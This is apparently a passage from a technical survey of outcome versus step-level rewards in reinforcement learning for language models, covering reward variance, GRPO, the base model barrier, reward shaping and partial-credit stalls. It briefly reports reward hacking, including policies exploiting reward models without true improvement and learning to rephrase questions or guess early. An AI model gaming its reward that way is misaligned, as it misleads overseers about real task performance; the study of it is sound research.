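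A ten-step task illustrates all three. The policy gets each step right independently with probability 1/2, and the final answer is correct only if all ten steps are right.

### Some signal instead of none

The policy solves this task once in 1,024 attempts, so a group of eight solutions contains a success only 0.8% of the time. In the remaining groups, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO makes no update.

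Suppose instead that the reward is 1 if the first step is right and 0 otherwise. A group now gives no signal only if its eight solutions all get the first step right or all get it wrong, which happens 0.8% of the time. The other groups show which first step is better.

A reward for the first step alone soon stops helping, because once the policy always gets that step right, all solutions score the same again. It would also miss most differences between real solutions, because even wrong ones usually begin with a correct step. If the reward is instead the share of the ten steps that are correct, the eight solutions in a group almost never all get the same score.

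### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how differences between rewards affect the speed of learning. Their setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores whole responses. They define the reward variance for a prompt $x$ as the variance of the reward $r$ over the responses $y$ that the policy $\pi$ might write:

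$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent samples. Responses that the policy almost never samples add little to this average, however different their rewards are. In the ten-step task, the outcome reward has a variance of about 0.001, and the share of correct steps has a variance of 0.025.

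Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes learning slow. The time $t$ that training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount satisfies

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{c}{L^2J^2}\cdot \text{Var}^{-1/3}$$

Time here is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, and $\text{Var}$ is the reward variance at the start, averaged over the training prompts. $L$ is the maximum length of a response, and $J$ limits how strongly the parameters can affect the scores behind the next-token probabilities. The constant $c$ depends on the size of the improvement and on the penalty for drifting from the original policy. The bound holds for improvement in any reward, including the true reward that the reward model is supposed to approximate.

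The proof starts from the gradient of the expected reward, in which each response counts in proportion to how far its reward lies from the mean. Responses within a distance $d$ of the mean contribute at most $2LJd$ to the length of the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining responses have a total probability of at most $\text{Var}/d^2$, so they contribute at most $4LJ\,\text{Var}/d^2$. With $d = \text{Var}^{1/3}$, the two limits add up to $6LJ\,\text{Var}^{1/3}$. (This leaves out the drift penalty, which changes only the constants.)

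The proof rules out a gradient that starts small but grows quickly. It shows that the reward variance grows at a rate of at most order $\text{Var}^{4/3}$, so a small initial variance takes time of at least order $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$ to become large, and until then the parameters barely move.

The theorem gives only a minimum time, and learning can take much longer. For example, suppose a task has one correct solution, and the policy is tabular, meaning it stores a separate number for every possible solution. With exact gradients, the correct solution's probability $p$ grows at a rate of about $p^2$ while it is small, so learning takes time of about $1/p$. If the correct solution becomes 1,000 times rarer, learning takes about 1,000 times as long, but the bound rises only tenfold. So the theorem is good evidence that low reward variance slows learning, but it doesn't reliably predict how much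 a graded reward would help.

### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

People usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while reward variance depends on the distances between them. Suppose the policy writes each of the four bakery solutions equally often, and their true order from best to worst is A, B, C, D. Two reward models score these solutions.

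| Reward model | A | B | C | D | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with small differences | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 6 of 6 | 0.0001 |
| Inaccurate, with one large difference | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3 of 6 | 0.157 |

The inaccurate model ranks B, C and D in exactly the wrong order, but a policy gradient would learn to write A much faster from it. Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen with any tabular starting policy. For each such policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow, while one that misranks nearly all pairs can make it fast. The fast one gives a high reward to a single good response, and the learning time is at most on the order of $1/\pi(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the starting probability of that response. Even fast learning therefore requires a policy that sometimes produces a good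 response.

Accuracy still matters. The theorem shows only that such reward models exist, and at almost any level of accuracy, some train a policy quickly and others slowly. For choosing the best of several finished responses, accuracy is all that matters, because only their ranking counts. A PRM that is excellent at choosing solutions may therefore train a policy slowly if it gives the policy's typical steps scores as close as 0.98 and 0.99.

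The same reward model can also suit one policy and not another. Razin and colleagues prove this with two reward models that each reward a different good response. Training with either model is fast for policies that already produce the response it rewards fairly often, and arbitrarily slow for policies that almost never do. Similarly, Setlur and colleagues found that a prover can distinguish between the policy's steps only if it is neither too weak nor too strong.

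Razin and colleagues ran their experiments with the language model Pythia-2.8B, on general prompts instead of mathematics problems. Since human ratings are expensive, they used a strong published reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true rewards without changing their order. They put all rewards on a common scale so that a larger variance meant better separation and not just larger numbers.

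Reward variance was 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained models, 0.26 for the true reward and 0.11 for the sixth model. The five trained models ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly, yet the policy improved significantly faster with less accurate models than with the perfectly accurate sixth model. For the first couple of epochs (passes over the training prompts), using a trained reward model increased the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. This advantage faded with longer training because of reward hacking.

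Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in the true reward after one epoch. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and 0.94 for an average of variance and overall accuracy. The negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general, because six models are very few and one of them was built to be accurate but produce slow learning.

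Reward variance alone is not enough for learning, because random rewards would also vary within every group without teaching the policy anything. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. The least accurate reward model gave the highest reward variance for every policy. Its own reward rose the most during training, but the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

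GRPO, however, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so both reward models in the table above would give advantages of about the same size. This helps only when the small differences are reliable. If the accurate model's scores differed by 0.01 but had random errors of 0.05, the division would enlarge the errors along with the differences. Similarly, Razin and colleagues note that when the true gradient is tiny, multiplying all rewards by a constant also multiplies the sampling noise. Doing so did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments. They also report that the theory's implications hold with GRPO.

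### Less noise per step

Graded rewards can also help when every group already has a signal. Suppose a solution's return is the sum of $H$ independent step rewards $r_1, \dots, r_H$, each with variance $v$, and the choice $a_t$ at step $t$ affects only $r_t$. If a training program credits step $t$ with the whole sum, the variance of that credit is

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{H} r_s\Big) = \sum_{s=1}^{H}\text{Var}(r_s) = Hv$$

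If it credits the step with its own reward, the variance is only $v$. The average update is the same in both cases, because the reward of any other step $s$ is independent of $a_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_s\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}[r_s]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t)\big] = 0$$

The other $H-1$ rewards thus add noise to the credit for step $t$ and nothing else.

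To see how large this noise is, suppose that each step of the ten-step task has one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of choosing the right step. The gradient of the log-probability is then +1/2 for a right step and −1/2 for a wrong one. Suppose also that each right step earns a reward of 1, and that we subtract the average reward as a baseline. A step's own credit is then +1/2 or −1/2, with the same sign as its gradient, so every sample gives an update of exactly 1/4. If each step's credit is instead the sum over all ten steps, the update still averages 1/4, but its standard deviation is 0.75. Averaging 9 samples reduces the noise to the size of the average update, while a task with 100 steps requires 99 samples.

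Process-supervised GRPO lies in between, because it credits each step with its own score and all later scores. A step therefore receives $(H+1)/2$ scores on average, or 5.5 in a ten-step solution.

A graded reward for the whole solution does not reduce this kind of noise. If every token's reward is the fraction of steps that are correct, the credit for the first step still depends on whether the other nine happen to be correct. Such a reward can make groups informative, but only step-level credit can remove the noise from other steps.

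Real step rewards are seldom independent, and a step's own score ignores its effect on later steps, as with writing out $3^{100}$ in full. Exact progress scores avoid the problem. Given the text so far, a step's expected progress is always zero, so the progress of different steps is uncorrelated even if one step strongly affects the next. The variance of the outcome reward on a problem therefore splits exactly among the steps:

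$$\text{Var}(R) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_t^2\big]$$

If the steps contribute equally to the variance of the outcome, each accounts for $1/H$ of it, but the shares can be very unequal. In the ten-step task, the prefix value starts at 1/1,024 and rises to 1/512 after a right first step or falls to 0 after a wrong one. The first step's progress is therefore only +1/1,024 or −1/1,024, while the tenth step accounts for half the variance of the outcome.

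The next table compares four kinds of credit for the first step. The noise is the standard deviation of the credit among solutions whose first step is right.

| Credit for the first step | Average if right, minus average if wrong | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.002 | 0.044 |
| Exact progress | 0.002 | 0 |
| Sum of all ten step scores | 1 | 1.5 |
| Its own step score | 1 | 0 |

Rewarding exact progress removes the noise but leaves the difference between a right and a wrong step as tiny as before. This agrees with the earlier result that rewarding the policy's own progress does not change the average update. Scoring steps for correctness makes the difference 512 times as large because it changes what training rewards. This change is also risky, since partial credit can leave a policy stuck on solutions that score well but never reach the answer.

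Exact progress scores contain no noise, so a program could scale them up without amplifying any, but they are hard to obtain. A method like VinePPO would need about 2,000 sampled continuations to estimate a prefix value of 1/512 with a standard error of 1/1,024. A learned PRM would have to predict equally small differences.

Razin and colleagues warn against confusing reward variance with gradient noise. Reward variance measures how much the rewards of the policy's solutions differ, and learning needs some of it. Gradient noise is the random error in an update calculated from a limited number of samples, and it slows learning. A developer can reduce gradient noise with larger groups, but the bound of Razin and colleagues assumes exact gradients, so it would apply even with unlimited samples.

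### Finding a solution one step at a time

On a ten-step problem, a policy trained with an outcome reward must get all ten steps right in one attempt before it can learn anything. With a reward for each step it gets right before its first mistake, it can learn the first step, then the second, and so on. Liu and colleagues prove how much this can speed up learning in a simple model of reasoning.

In their model, the policy chooses between two steps $H$ times, and only one of the $2^H$ paths leads to the correct answer. The policy stores a separate probability for each choice, initially 1/2. After each sampled path, the update multiplies the odds of every rewarded step by $e^{\eta r}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $r$ is the reward. Training should continue until the policy finds the correct path with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

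With an outcome reward, nothing changes until the policy happens to sample the whole correct path, which takes $2^H$ samples on average. Each success makes the next one more likely. After $i$ successes, every right step on the path has probability $1/(1+e^{-\eta i})$, so the next success takes an average of $(1+e^{-\eta i})^H$ samples. Adding up these waiting times gives at least order

$$\frac{2^H}{\eta H}$$

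With the step rewards of VPPO, every step before the first error in a wrong solution earns $\alpha$. Half of all samples begin with the right first step, so the policy learns this step quickly. After that, nearly all samples reach the second choice, and about half of them get it right. Each choice takes at most order $\log(H/\varepsilon)/(\eta\alpha)$ samples, and the total is at most order

$$\frac{H}{\eta\alpha}\log\frac{H}{\varepsilon}$$

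For fixed $\eta$, $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, this is order $H\log H$ instead of $2^H/H$. If $\eta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the argument gives at most about 220 samples on average for ten steps with step rewards, while the first success with an outcome reward takes 1,024. For thirty steps, the bound with step rewards is about 800 samples, and the first success with an outcome reward takes more than a billion.

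Graded rewards speed up learning because they reward the next step as soon as the policy reaches it regularly. Differences between rewards are not enough on their own. If only the first step were rewarded, rewards would differ within nearly every group at the start, but the policy would learn that step and then stop improving.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Errors of the PRM.** The theorem assumes that the PRM always finds the first error. On flawed solutions from ProcessBench, the PRM that Liu and colleagues used found the exact step 63% of the time. It flagged an earlier step in 25% of cases, a later one in 7%, and no step at all in 5%. Liu and colleagues consider only late detections harmful, because they reward a wrong step. An early detection still withholds credit from sound steps, which would slow down the search in the tree.
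- **Other correct paths.** Most problems have more than one solution, and a model can often repair a mistake. Both make a success more likely than a single path suggests.
- **Learning from other problems.** The policy in the model stores its choices separately, so it cannot learn a step on an easy problem and use it on a hard one. Language models can.
- **Pretraining.** The policy in the model starts by guessing. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B-Base already solved 59% of a standard set of 500 MATH problems.

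The last point probably explains much of the gap between the exponential saving in this theorem and the modest gains over GRPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The saving is exponential only on problems the policy almost never solves, and a dataset like MATH has few of those for a capable model.

### Beyond what the base model can produce

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, take pretraining into account. They ask how far reinforcement learning can improve a base model (the model that training starts from) and how many reward queries this takes.

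In this setting, an answer has $N$ tokens with $k$ options each, and every problem has exactly one correct answer. The policy is linear, meaning training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features. Under a margin condition, some setting of this layer scores the correct next token at least $\gamma$ above every other token whenever all earlier tokens are correct. The outcome reward is 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

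If the policy that generates the samples answers each problem in a set correctly with probability at least $p$, training can reduce the error on these problems to $\varepsilon$ in about $1/(p\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors and how common such problems are. This number is manageable if $p$ is 1%. But if the base model does no better than random guessing, $p$ is $k^{-N}$ for an answer of $N$ tokens with $k$ choices per token, so the number of updates grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

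The error over all problems therefore depends on the base model's weakest ones. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile $Q(\varepsilon)$ as the probability of a correct answer that the base model exceeds on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of problems. Their best method with outcome rewards needs about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\Big(\frac{1}{Q(\varepsilon)}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

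queries, with $1/Q(\varepsilon)$ capped at $k^N$. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer with a probability above 1% on 90% of problems and is reduced to guessing on the rest. For an error of 10%, the term $1/Q(\varepsilon)$ is about 100. For an error of 5%, the policy must also learn some of the problems on which the base model guesses, and the term jumps to $k^N$.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier, and they prove that no algorithm using only outcome rewards can avoid it in the worst case. Sampling several answers per problem reduces the number of updates and queries, but the number of queries can still grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Better pretraining does not remove the barrier either. Any pretraining method can leave $Q(\varepsilon)$ as low as $k^{-N}$ if it has fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples. When there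 are clearly more examples than that, ordinary supervised training already reaches an error of about $\varepsilon$, so reinforcement learning has little left to improve.

The barrier is finding correct answers rather than judging them. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu point out that a reward model may be learnable from a moderate number of whole solutions, but the policy might still have to query it exponentially many times before finding an answer that earns a reward.

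Process rewards remove the exponential cost in this setting. After each token, the reward shows whether everything so far matches the correct answer. The algorithm first lets the policy try a whole answer. If that fails, it builds one token by token, drawing each next token again until the reward accepts it. The number of queries is now about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\Big(N\min\Big(\frac{1}{Q_{\text{token}}(\varepsilon)},\,k\Big)+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

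where the token-level quantile $Q_{\text{token}}$ is defined like $Q$, but for the least likely token of the correct answer instead of the whole answer. If the base model gives each of 100 correct tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.00003, so finding it takes about 38,000 attempts on average. Token by token, it takes about 111 draws. Even random guessing costs only order $Nk$ queries instead of $k^N$.

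This saving depends on a checker that never errs and accepts only one sequence. Such a checker is in effect an answer key, which the algorithm can recover one token at a time. Training then amounts to supervised learning on the full answer. A real PRM has no such key, and ordinary GRPO samples complete solutions without going back to retry a token.

A synthetic experiment shows that the retries are not essential. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu trained a linear model on 128-token answers, with 32 options for each token, then trained it further with ordinary policy gradients on its own samples. The problems came in 32 clusters, and at the centers of four of them, the base model gave the correct answer a probability below one in a trillion. With outcome rewards, the average probability on these four stayed at zero, and the overall test error leveled off. With process rewards, which were again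 free of errors, both kept improving.

The evidence from a real language model is weaker. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu sampled 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems from Qwen3-8B-Base and from Qwen3-8B, the version with further training for reasoning. The trained model did better across most of the difficulty range, but both had an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest problems. This fits the predicted barrier, but 64 samples per problem are too few to establish it. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time would have a 73% chance of failing all 64 attempts. The comparison also does not separate the effect of outcome rewards from that of other training.

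Assuming that only one response is correct overstates the barrier for mathematics. A checker that compares only the final number accepts any wording and any method, so the chance of success need not shrink exponentially with every extra token. The lower bounds also describe the worst case, in which practice on some problems helps little with others.

Process rewards help only if the policy sometimes produces the right next step. It may not do so on the olympiad problems of Yang and colleagues, because continuing from the correct part of a failed solution did not help there. On such problems, even a perfect PRM would have few good steps to reward.

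## When do graded rewards add nothing or slow learning?

Step rewards turn an exponential search into a nearly linear one in the ten-step task. However, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes takes at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards, as long as the data have good coverage. Both results are correct, and the apparent conflict comes mostly from what coverage means for text.

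### When outcomes are enough

The theorem is about offline learning, in which an algorithm gets a fixed set of past attempts and cannot sample new ones. Each attempt comes with its total reward, which is the sum of hidden rewards for its $H$ steps. Coverage compares how often a policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with how often the data do:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{h,\,s,\,a}\; \frac{P_\pi(s_h = s,\ a_h = a)}{P_{\text{data}}(s_h = s,\ a_h = a)}$$

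Suppose we collect data from a robot that passes through ten rooms in a fixed order and leaves each by one of two doors, chosen at random. A policy that always takes the better door takes it twice as often as the robot did, so $C$ is 2. Comparing whole routes instead of single choices would give a ratio of 1,024, because each route makes up 1/1,024 of the data.

The method turns outcome data into process data. It uses least squares on half the attempts to fit a reward to every state and action, so that the fitted rewards along each route add up to the observed total. It then labels the steps in the other half with these rewards, and any algorithm that learns from step rewards can train on them. If the totals contain no noise, a few dozen routes are enough to calculate how much better one door is than the other in every room.

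For $n$ attempts and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the fitted rewards misjudge the expected total of a policy by at most order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The obvious worry is that errors cancel in the data but not under a new policy. The fitted rewards might be too high before some room and too low after it. However, many routes pass through the same room, and what happens afterwards does not depend on how the robot got there. If the error before the room varied from route to route, the later errors could not cancel it on all of them, and the totals would not fit.

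A perfect fit therefore means that the error accumulated before a state $s$ is the same on every covered route to it. If we call this error $c(s)$, a step from $s$ to $s'$ has error $c(s') - c(s)$, and these differences telescope along any route. They also cancel for a new policy, as long as it stays in states the data cover.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how much data is needed when only the total reward of each attempt is recorded. If every step reward lies between 0 and 1 and the data has good coverage, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, where $H$ is the number of steps per attempt. The lower bound with step rewards is on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so learning from total rewards takes at most about $H$ times that minimum.

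### Why the exponential gap comes back

All of this assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. In mathematics, a solution usually reaches the right answer only if every step works, so the outcome is a product of zeros and ones. Ren and Xie prove that offline learning from such outcomes can take on the order of $2^H$ attempts, even when $C$ is at most 2. By their bound, getting within 1/8 of the best success rate can take more than 256 attempts for ten steps and more than 268 million for thirty. If the robot earns a reward only for ten right doors in a row, 1,023 of the 1,024 routes return 0, which gives least squares almost no information. Ren and Xie also prove polynomial bounds for rules between a sum and a product, provided that differences between step rewards remain visible enough in the outcome.

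We could turn the product back into a sum by giving the whole reward in the last room and adding the robot's past choices to the state. But in random data, only one route in 512 reaches the last room with nine right choices, so $C$ rises from 2 to 1,024.

Language models are usually in this position because their state is the whole text so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word never share a state again. Coverage of states is therefore no better than coverage of whole solutions, which Jia and colleagues acknowledge for models that treat each token as an action. If a problem has one correct solution and the model that wrote the data produces it with probability $p$, then $C$ is $1/p$ for a policy that always writes it. The theorem still holds, but $C$ contains the exponential factor. This matches the base model barrier of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu.

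Step labels on a fixed set of texts would not remove the need for exponentially many samples either. In a hundred random attempts at the ten-step task, the longest correct beginning is typically six or seven steps. A policy that explores can go further, because its new samples build on the steps it has already learned. So for text, much of the exponential advantage of step rewards comes from the better data they lead the policy to write.

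Exploration can also work with outcome rewards alone. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that needs a number of samples polynomial in the number of steps and in the task's coverability, which is the coverage the best possible dataset would provide. But the gap between outcome and step rewards can be exponential even when solutions are short. In a two-step problem constructed in the paper, outcome rewards require a number of samples exponential in $d$, the number of reward parameters, while step rewards require about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

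Chen and colleagues also warn against fitting a reward model to outcomes and then exploring with it, because the policy can get stuck where it never collects the data that would correct the model. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and values together as new data arrive.

### Getting stuck on half-right answers

Partial credit can do worse than add nothing. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that policy gradients can stall near outputs that are mediocre but likely. They analyze a single prompt with a finite number of possible outputs, exact gradients and a very small learning rate. Each output $y$ has a logit $z_y$, a score that the softmax function turns into its probability $\pi(y)$. If the outputs share no features, training changes the logit at the rate

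$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - V\big], \qquad V = \sum_{y'} \pi(y')\,r(y')$$

The bracket is the advantage. Since training multiplies it by $\pi(y)$, the logit of a rare output grows slowly however good the output is.

Shang and colleagues ran simulations with a reward of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. Suppose that at the start of training the policy produces the best output 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20%, and each of 79 bad ones 1%. The table compares this graded reward with one that gives the mediocre output −1.

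| | Mediocre output gets 0.8 | Mediocre output gets −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward $V$ | −0.62 | −0.98 |
| Growth of the best output's logit | +0.016 | +0.020 |
| Growth of the mediocre output's logit | +0.284 | −0.004 |
| Relative change in the best output's probability, per unit of time | −3.8% | +2.1% |
| Reward variance | 0.54 | 0.04 |

With the graded reward, the mediocre output's logit grows about 18 times as fast as the best output's, so the best output becomes less likely. As the policy concentrates on the mediocre output, $V$ approaches 0.8 and the mediocre output's advantage approaches zero. By then the best output is so rare that its logit hardly moves.

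If the best output starts with probability $p$, training with the graded reward takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$ to get close to the best reward. Training with the reward that treats the mediocre output as bad takes at most order $1/p$. The difference grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, and in this sense the policy can stall for arbitrarily long. But the ratio between the two bounds is only $p^{-1/13}$, ignoring constants, or about 2.9 when $p$ is one in a million. The actual slowdown may be much larger, since $p^{-14/13}$ is a lower bound.

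In the table, the graded reward has higher variance but still does worse. This is consistent with the theorem of Razin and colleagues that low initial variance makes learning slow, because high variance does not guarantee fast learning. Here the variance starts high and collapses once the policy writes almost only the mediocre output.

Whether partial credit causes a stall also depends on how similar the outputs are. If they share features, each output's logit receives an additional push from the others:

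$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \pi(y')\,\big[r(y') - V\big]\,\langle \phi(y'), \phi(y)\rangle$$

where $\phi(y)$ is the feature vector of output $y$. If the best and mediocre outputs had an inner product of 0.5, the mediocre one would add 0.142 to the growth of the best one's logit, nearly nine times what the best output contributes itself. When the two are extremely similar, rewarding the mediocre output may even be necessary for reaching the best one. With a negative inner product, the stall gets longer and can become permanent.

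This largely explains why the conclusion of the speed-up theorems is different. In Liu and colleagues' tree model, a partly correct path consists of the first steps of the correct path, so learning those steps always brings the policy closer to the full path. A mediocre answer to a general request is not necessarily the beginning of a good one.

Shang and colleagues compared a partial reward with an all-or-nothing reward by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. They took general prompts and added two requirements that a program can check, for example that the response must start with a verb. All prompts in a dataset had the same two requirements. The partial reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, the partial reward could lead it to learn only the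 easier one, while it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two requirements were about equally hard at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

Once every response meets the easy demand, the partial rewards in a group are 0.5 and 1, which GRPO normalizes to the same advantages as 0 and 1. A fully correct response would then contribute as much to learning as it does with the all-or-nothing reward. The likely problem is that the policy has almost stopped writing such responses by this point.

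For some pairs of demands in the experiments, however, the model learned both quickly from partial rewards, even though one was much harder at the start and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Partial rewards are also useful when the policy almost never gets everything right. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which starting with partial rewards and then switching to all-or-nothing rewards gave better results than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout. This order makes sense because partial credit helps most before the first successes, and is most harmful once it lets the policy stop improving after meeting only some of the demands.

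### Does partial credit change which policy is best?

A stall costs time, but partial credit can also make the wrong policy optimal. A policy that collects many points along the way and never finishes may earn more than one that finishes. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell gave a way to add step rewards without this risk, known as potential-based shaping. A developer chooses any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds the following bonus to each step from $s$ to $s'$:

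$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi$ is zero for every finished solution, the proof takes one line. The bonuses of a solution telescope:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

This total depends only on the problem, so it shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

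Suppose the potential $\Phi$ is the number of sound lines written so far. In the bakery problem, solution C has two sound lines and then wrongly converts 1/4 to 40%. Its shaping rewards are +1, +1 and then −2, because $\Phi$ drops to zero at the end, so the partial credit cancels out. If the training program credits each step with all rewards from that step onward, shaping acts as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged.

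For text, an advantage is a shaped reward of this kind, with the prefix value as the potential. In their paper on coverage, Jia and colleagues prove more generally that using any policy's advantages as step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. They also show that this doesn't hold for the values themselves, by constructing a task in which the policy that collects the most value earns a total reward at least 1/3 below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. Setlur and colleagues saw a similar failure when they rewarded a policy with prefix values and it learned only to rephrase the question.

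In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) wanted to let failed solutions keep their partial credit without changing which policy is best. Their method needs one reference solution per problem, from which a language model can extract a list of $n$ reasoning points. These are intermediate results, such as a proved lemma, and the last point is the final answer. Segment $t$ of a solution earns $\phi(s_t) - \phi(s_{t-1})$, where $s_t$ is the partial solution after that segment and $\phi(s)$ is the number of points that $s$ has reached. The count starts at zero, so the segments together earn $\phi(s_T)$, the number of points reached by the whole solution.

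Simply counting the points a solution reaches would penalize better methods. If the reference solution has ten points, including the final answer, a shortcut that reaches three of the others and then the answer would earn 4, while a failed solution could earn 9. Progressive point matching therefore also counts a point as reached when the solution has reached every point that depends on it. Every other point is a prerequisite of the final answer, so any solution with the right answer earns all ten.

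This preserves the best policies if some policy always reaches the answer. The total is at most $n$, and it equals $n$ only when the solution reaches the answer. The policies with the highest expected total are therefore exactly those that always reach the answer, which are also the best policies under an outcome reward.

This condition can fail on hard problems. Suppose one policy always earns nine of the ten points but never solves the problem, while another solves it half the time and otherwise earns nothing. The first averages 9 points and the second 5, so the graded reward favors the first.

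Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on synthetic word problems of adjustable length. The table shows success rates after 400 million training tokens. A Gemini model judged which points each solution had reached, and in another run it judged whether each segment was logically correct.

| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
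| Final answer | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points reached, one score per solution | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, credited by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the short problems, crediting segments for points did slightly worse than checking the final answer, and rewarding correctness did much worse. Segment-level credit did better only on longer problems, where successes are rare. This fits the speed-up theorems, but the method also had access to a reference solution, which ordinary GRPO does not use. On real mathematics, progressive point matching scored higher than GRPO on held-out problems (45.9% vs. 44.1%) but lower on the 2025 AIME (53.5% vs. 56.0%).

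The length limit during training also changed what the policy learned. On problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, a policy trained with a 4,000-token limit did better than one trained with an 8,000-token limit when both were tested at 16,000 tokens. The 8,000-token policy had learned to guess early and stop. Fu and colleagues suspect that it learned this because guessing let it finish within the limit, while the 4,000-token policy could never finish and so earned rewards only for intermediate points.

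### How fine does the grading need to be?

Much coarser grades may be enough. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a model serves simulated customers. In the retail part, the agent uses tools to look up and change orders, and a program checks the database at the end. For each random seed, the team collected one batch of attempts from Qwen3-14B and used it to train several copies of the model, each with a different reward. They gave each copy a single update and clipped all updates to the same size, so the copies differed only in what they had learned from the reward.

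| Reward and credit | Average score on held-out tasks | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 | 5 |
| Right or wrong, same credit for every turn | 0.484 | 5 |
| Continuous progress, same credit for every turn | 0.563 | 5 |
| Three levels (0, 0.5, 1), same credit for every turn | 0.560 | 5 |
| Continuous progress, credit moved to turns that made progress | 0.510 | 5 |
| Continuous progress, credit moved to random turns | 0.513 | 4 |

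The continuous reward beat the right-or-wrong reward by 0.079, and a three-level reward kept 0.076 of that gain, or 96%. A plausible reason is that the gain comes mainly from groups in which every attempt fails. A middle level is enough to separate those attempts, and GRPO's normalization removes much of the remaining difference between coarse and fine grades.

However, 96% is far too precise for five seeds. The gap between the three-level and continuous rewards ranged from −0.078 to +0.055 across seeds, and the 95% confidence interval for the average gap is about −0.07 to +0.07. Three levels could therefore provide almost none of the gain or nearly twice the full gain. The size of the full gain is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.009 to 0.149.

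Surprisingly, moving credit to the turns that made progress was about as harmful as moving it to random turns. In 98% of attempts, all measurable progress came from a single turn, the final change to the database. But a success takes five to eight tool calls, including lookups. An agent must look up an order before exchanging it, for example, but lookups don't change the database, so those turns got no credit. In a simulation, concentrating credit helped only when the checker could verify more than about 80% of the necessary steps.

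The evidence against concentrating credit is stronger than the evidence for three levels. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with an agent based on Llama 3.1, and concentrating credit did worse by 0.048 over 32 seeds, then by 0.054 over another 20. These results apply to credit based on database changes, which gives nothing to turns that only look up information. A PRM that also gives credit for useful look-ups would not have this problem. For example, Fan and colleagues' decision model scored every step, and adding its scores to GRPO improved the agents.

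## How often are step labels wrong, and can they be repaired?

The theorems about faster learning assume a checker that always finds the first mistake. Real PRMs learn from labels that contain errors, and they reproduce many of those errors when they score new solutions.

### Human labels

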